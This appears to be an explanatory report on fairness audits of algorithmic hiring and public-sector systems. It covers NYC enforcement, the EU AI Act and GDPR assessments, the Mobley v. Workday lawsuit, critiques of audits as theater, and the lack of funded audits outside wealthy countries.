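The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law, but few applicants know enough to complain. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers obey the law.

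The department had also reviewed audits from 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Those steps would bring enforcement closer to a contextual audit, because staff could see how a recruiter uses a score.

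The right to avoid a tool is also limited. DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant.

### The EU's fundamental-rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some customers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. The assessment must cover:

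1. how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often;
2. which groups of people the use is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face;
3. how people will oversee the system;
4. what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

This assessment is closer to a contextual audit than New York's calculation, because it starts from how one organisation uses the system. It doesn't prescribe a statistical test. The organisation must send the results to a regulator, and can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the vendor.

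Article 27 doesn't mention consultation. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required larger organisations to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, but lawmakers dropped this requirement.

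Amsterdam would have had to assess a system like Smart Check under Article 27. A private shop chain that uses software to screen CVs would not, although the Act classes such software as high-risk. The chain would have to inform its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but this duty does not give them a say in its use.

Article 35 of the GDPR is worded more strongly. An organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk must assess the effect on them and, "where appropriate", seek the views of those people or their representatives. This applies to private employers too. The retailer could argue that consultation isn't appropriate, but it would need a reason, which the AI Act doesn't require.

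The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment agreed in May 2026 moved the date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027, as Galdón-Clavell notes. Until then, an agency such as Barcelona Activa can keep using a vendor's search tool without an Article 27 assessment.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has taken a different approach from New York. Amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer that never audits its software could break this law without knowing it, so employers have some reason to audit.

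California's legislature has considered regulating the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. In October 2026, *California creates independent AI auditors* (Belsky, 2026) described the two bills as central to the state's effort to oversee AI at work. Its headline says California is already creating the auditors, but its summary says the state is still "moving to create" independent oversight, so it is unclear from the article whether either bill is law. An employer should check the final text of both before hiring an auditor.

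Enrolment would make it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about them, but a vendor could still choose the most lenient auditor on the list.

### Who is liable, the vendor or the customer?

An employer is responsible for how it selects staff, even if another company wrote the software. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who analysed pymetrics's results job by job, said the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). A lawsuit against the software company Workday may show that the vendor shares that exposure.

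Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that companies using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Judge Rita Lin has let the case proceed on the theory that Workday can count as an employer under federal law, because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do. The customers can still be sued as well.

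In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at each customer. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) explains that the judge still accepted the recommendation system as a "unified policy" for this purpose. The shared injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so the applicants' different qualifications didn't matter at that stage.

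Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In June 2026 the judge ruled that it must face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July she refused to let the company immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These decisions are preliminary, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a motion to dismiss tests only whether the plaintiffs would have a claim if everything they allege were true.

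On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to let the plaintiffs represent potentially millions of applicants in further claims. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer switches them on and configures them. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

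Workday's defence relies on the claim that the effect of its software depends on where and how it is used. If each customer's configuration determines the effect, an audit that pools hundreds of customers is weak evidence about any one of them, and each employer needs its own audit. If the plaintiffs are right that one system treats applicants the same way everywhere, a test of the shared software is more informative. The retailer can prepare for either outcome by recording who turned on each feature, who set the pass mark and which version was running. Without that record, the vendor and the retailer could blame each other, and an applicant would struggle to show which was responsible.

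### The charge that audits legitimise harmful systems

ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that audits often protect companies instead of the people their systems judge. A company hires the auditor, who has a reason to choose measures that the system will pass. The auditor tests the software outside the setting where it is used. The company then cites the result in court and in its advertising, while regulators and the public may conclude that no further scrutiny is needed. Even if the auditor finds bias, the company usually has no duty to correct it.

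Good evidence supports parts of this argument. The New York reports make broad claims based on weak data, and the city's law does not require anyone to fix the problems an audit finds. Birhane and her co-authors reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups. They found that only some audits led to accountability, such as a redesign, a recall or a change in the law.

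The claim that audits make things worse is harder to support. To test it, researchers would need to compare how much scrutiny audited systems and similar unaudited ones later attracted. The post doesn't make this comparison. Most systems get no scrutiny, so an audit that changes nothing may not have replaced any.

Some audits have also helped to stop systems. Amsterdam ended Smart Check after its own tests. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered experts to examine the city's facial recognition system for finding fugitives. They showed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the courts declared the system unconstitutional, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount. The experts had court-ordered access and a judge who could act on their findings, both of which a consultant hired by a vendor usually lacks.

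*Fairness Audits as Theater* proposes giving affected people more power. They would help write the public description of a system and have the right to know about it, challenge its decisions, obtain a remedy and take part in deciding whether anyone uses it. The paper also suggests limits that trigger action. For example, if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than the others', the organisation would have to justify the system in writing before using it. These proposals directly address affected people's lack of power, but an organisation can stage participation as easily as an audit. A limit is harder to fake if someone outside the organisation sets it and checks the figures.

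Another reply is to examine how an organisation works as well as what its software produces. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls this "assurance", a term from accounting. An assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, using a set list of questions for each group. The assessor then rates each stage of the work against a table of good practice and writes a report with recommendations. This can begin before the system is in use, when changes are cheaper.

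The researchers tried it on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They report that it found problems specific to each system. Two trials can't show that such reports lead to repairs, and Kim and colleagues call the evidence early. They also describe assurance as constructive and potentially voluntary, which may persuade more companies to cooperate but wouldn't persuade a company that would rather not know about its system's problems.

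### Who pays for audits

In much of the world, the more common problem is that nobody audits the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for audits and assessments by outsiders, including hired ones, of systems in use across Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in a decade, and between ten and fifteen under their strictest definition, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms.

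The exact count is uncertain. The paper lists only six published cases that seem to fit its definition of an audit: one in Brazil, two in Argentina and three in India. It also mentions more than a dozen lighter assessments in Chile and thirteen by Eticas, the authors' own organisation. Counting these would bring the total to well over twenty, but even several times that many would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live.

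When an audit isn't published, the public can miss what it found. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas carried out an unpublished audit of a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children and suggested alerts for the top 5%. It predicted whether the child protection agency would separate a child from the family, which happened to about 3 in every 1,000 children. The designers chose this outcome because it was the easiest to predict.

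The developers cited a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, where 1 is perfect. At its alert threshold, however, the model flagged only 73% of the children whom the agency separated. If it performed the same way on all 3.9 million children, it would have flagged 195,000, including about 8,500 of the 11,700 separated. Roughly one alert in 23 would have been correct. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none.

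Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone followed the recommendations, and they assume the model is still in use.

They attribute the shortage of audits to too few organisations being willing to pay for them. All the work they describe took place because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. As far as they know, no major funder of AI in Africa, Asia or the Pacific requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Their thirteen assessments in these regions were small and cheap, and the developers cooperated. But a team that made every recommended change received no certificate, contract or further funding for doing so.

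This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from projects that had already found a funder, so it is less useful for explaining what prevented the others. Amnesty International had the resources to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. The paper calls weak state institutions "the binding constraint", which fits poorly with its claim that the gap is about funding and not capacity. Eticas also carries out audits, so it would benefit if funders had to buy them.

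Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require an evaluation of every system they support, pay for it from the system's budget and secure publication by contract before anyone knows the results. They cite evidence from medicine to support committing to publication in advance. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, 57% reported a benefit before researchers had to register their trials in advance, compared with 8% afterwards. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, but the size of the drop suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to report.

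The contract matters because funding alone doesn't guarantee a public report. The institution that paid for the child-welfare model also prompted its audit, but the findings stayed private for six years.
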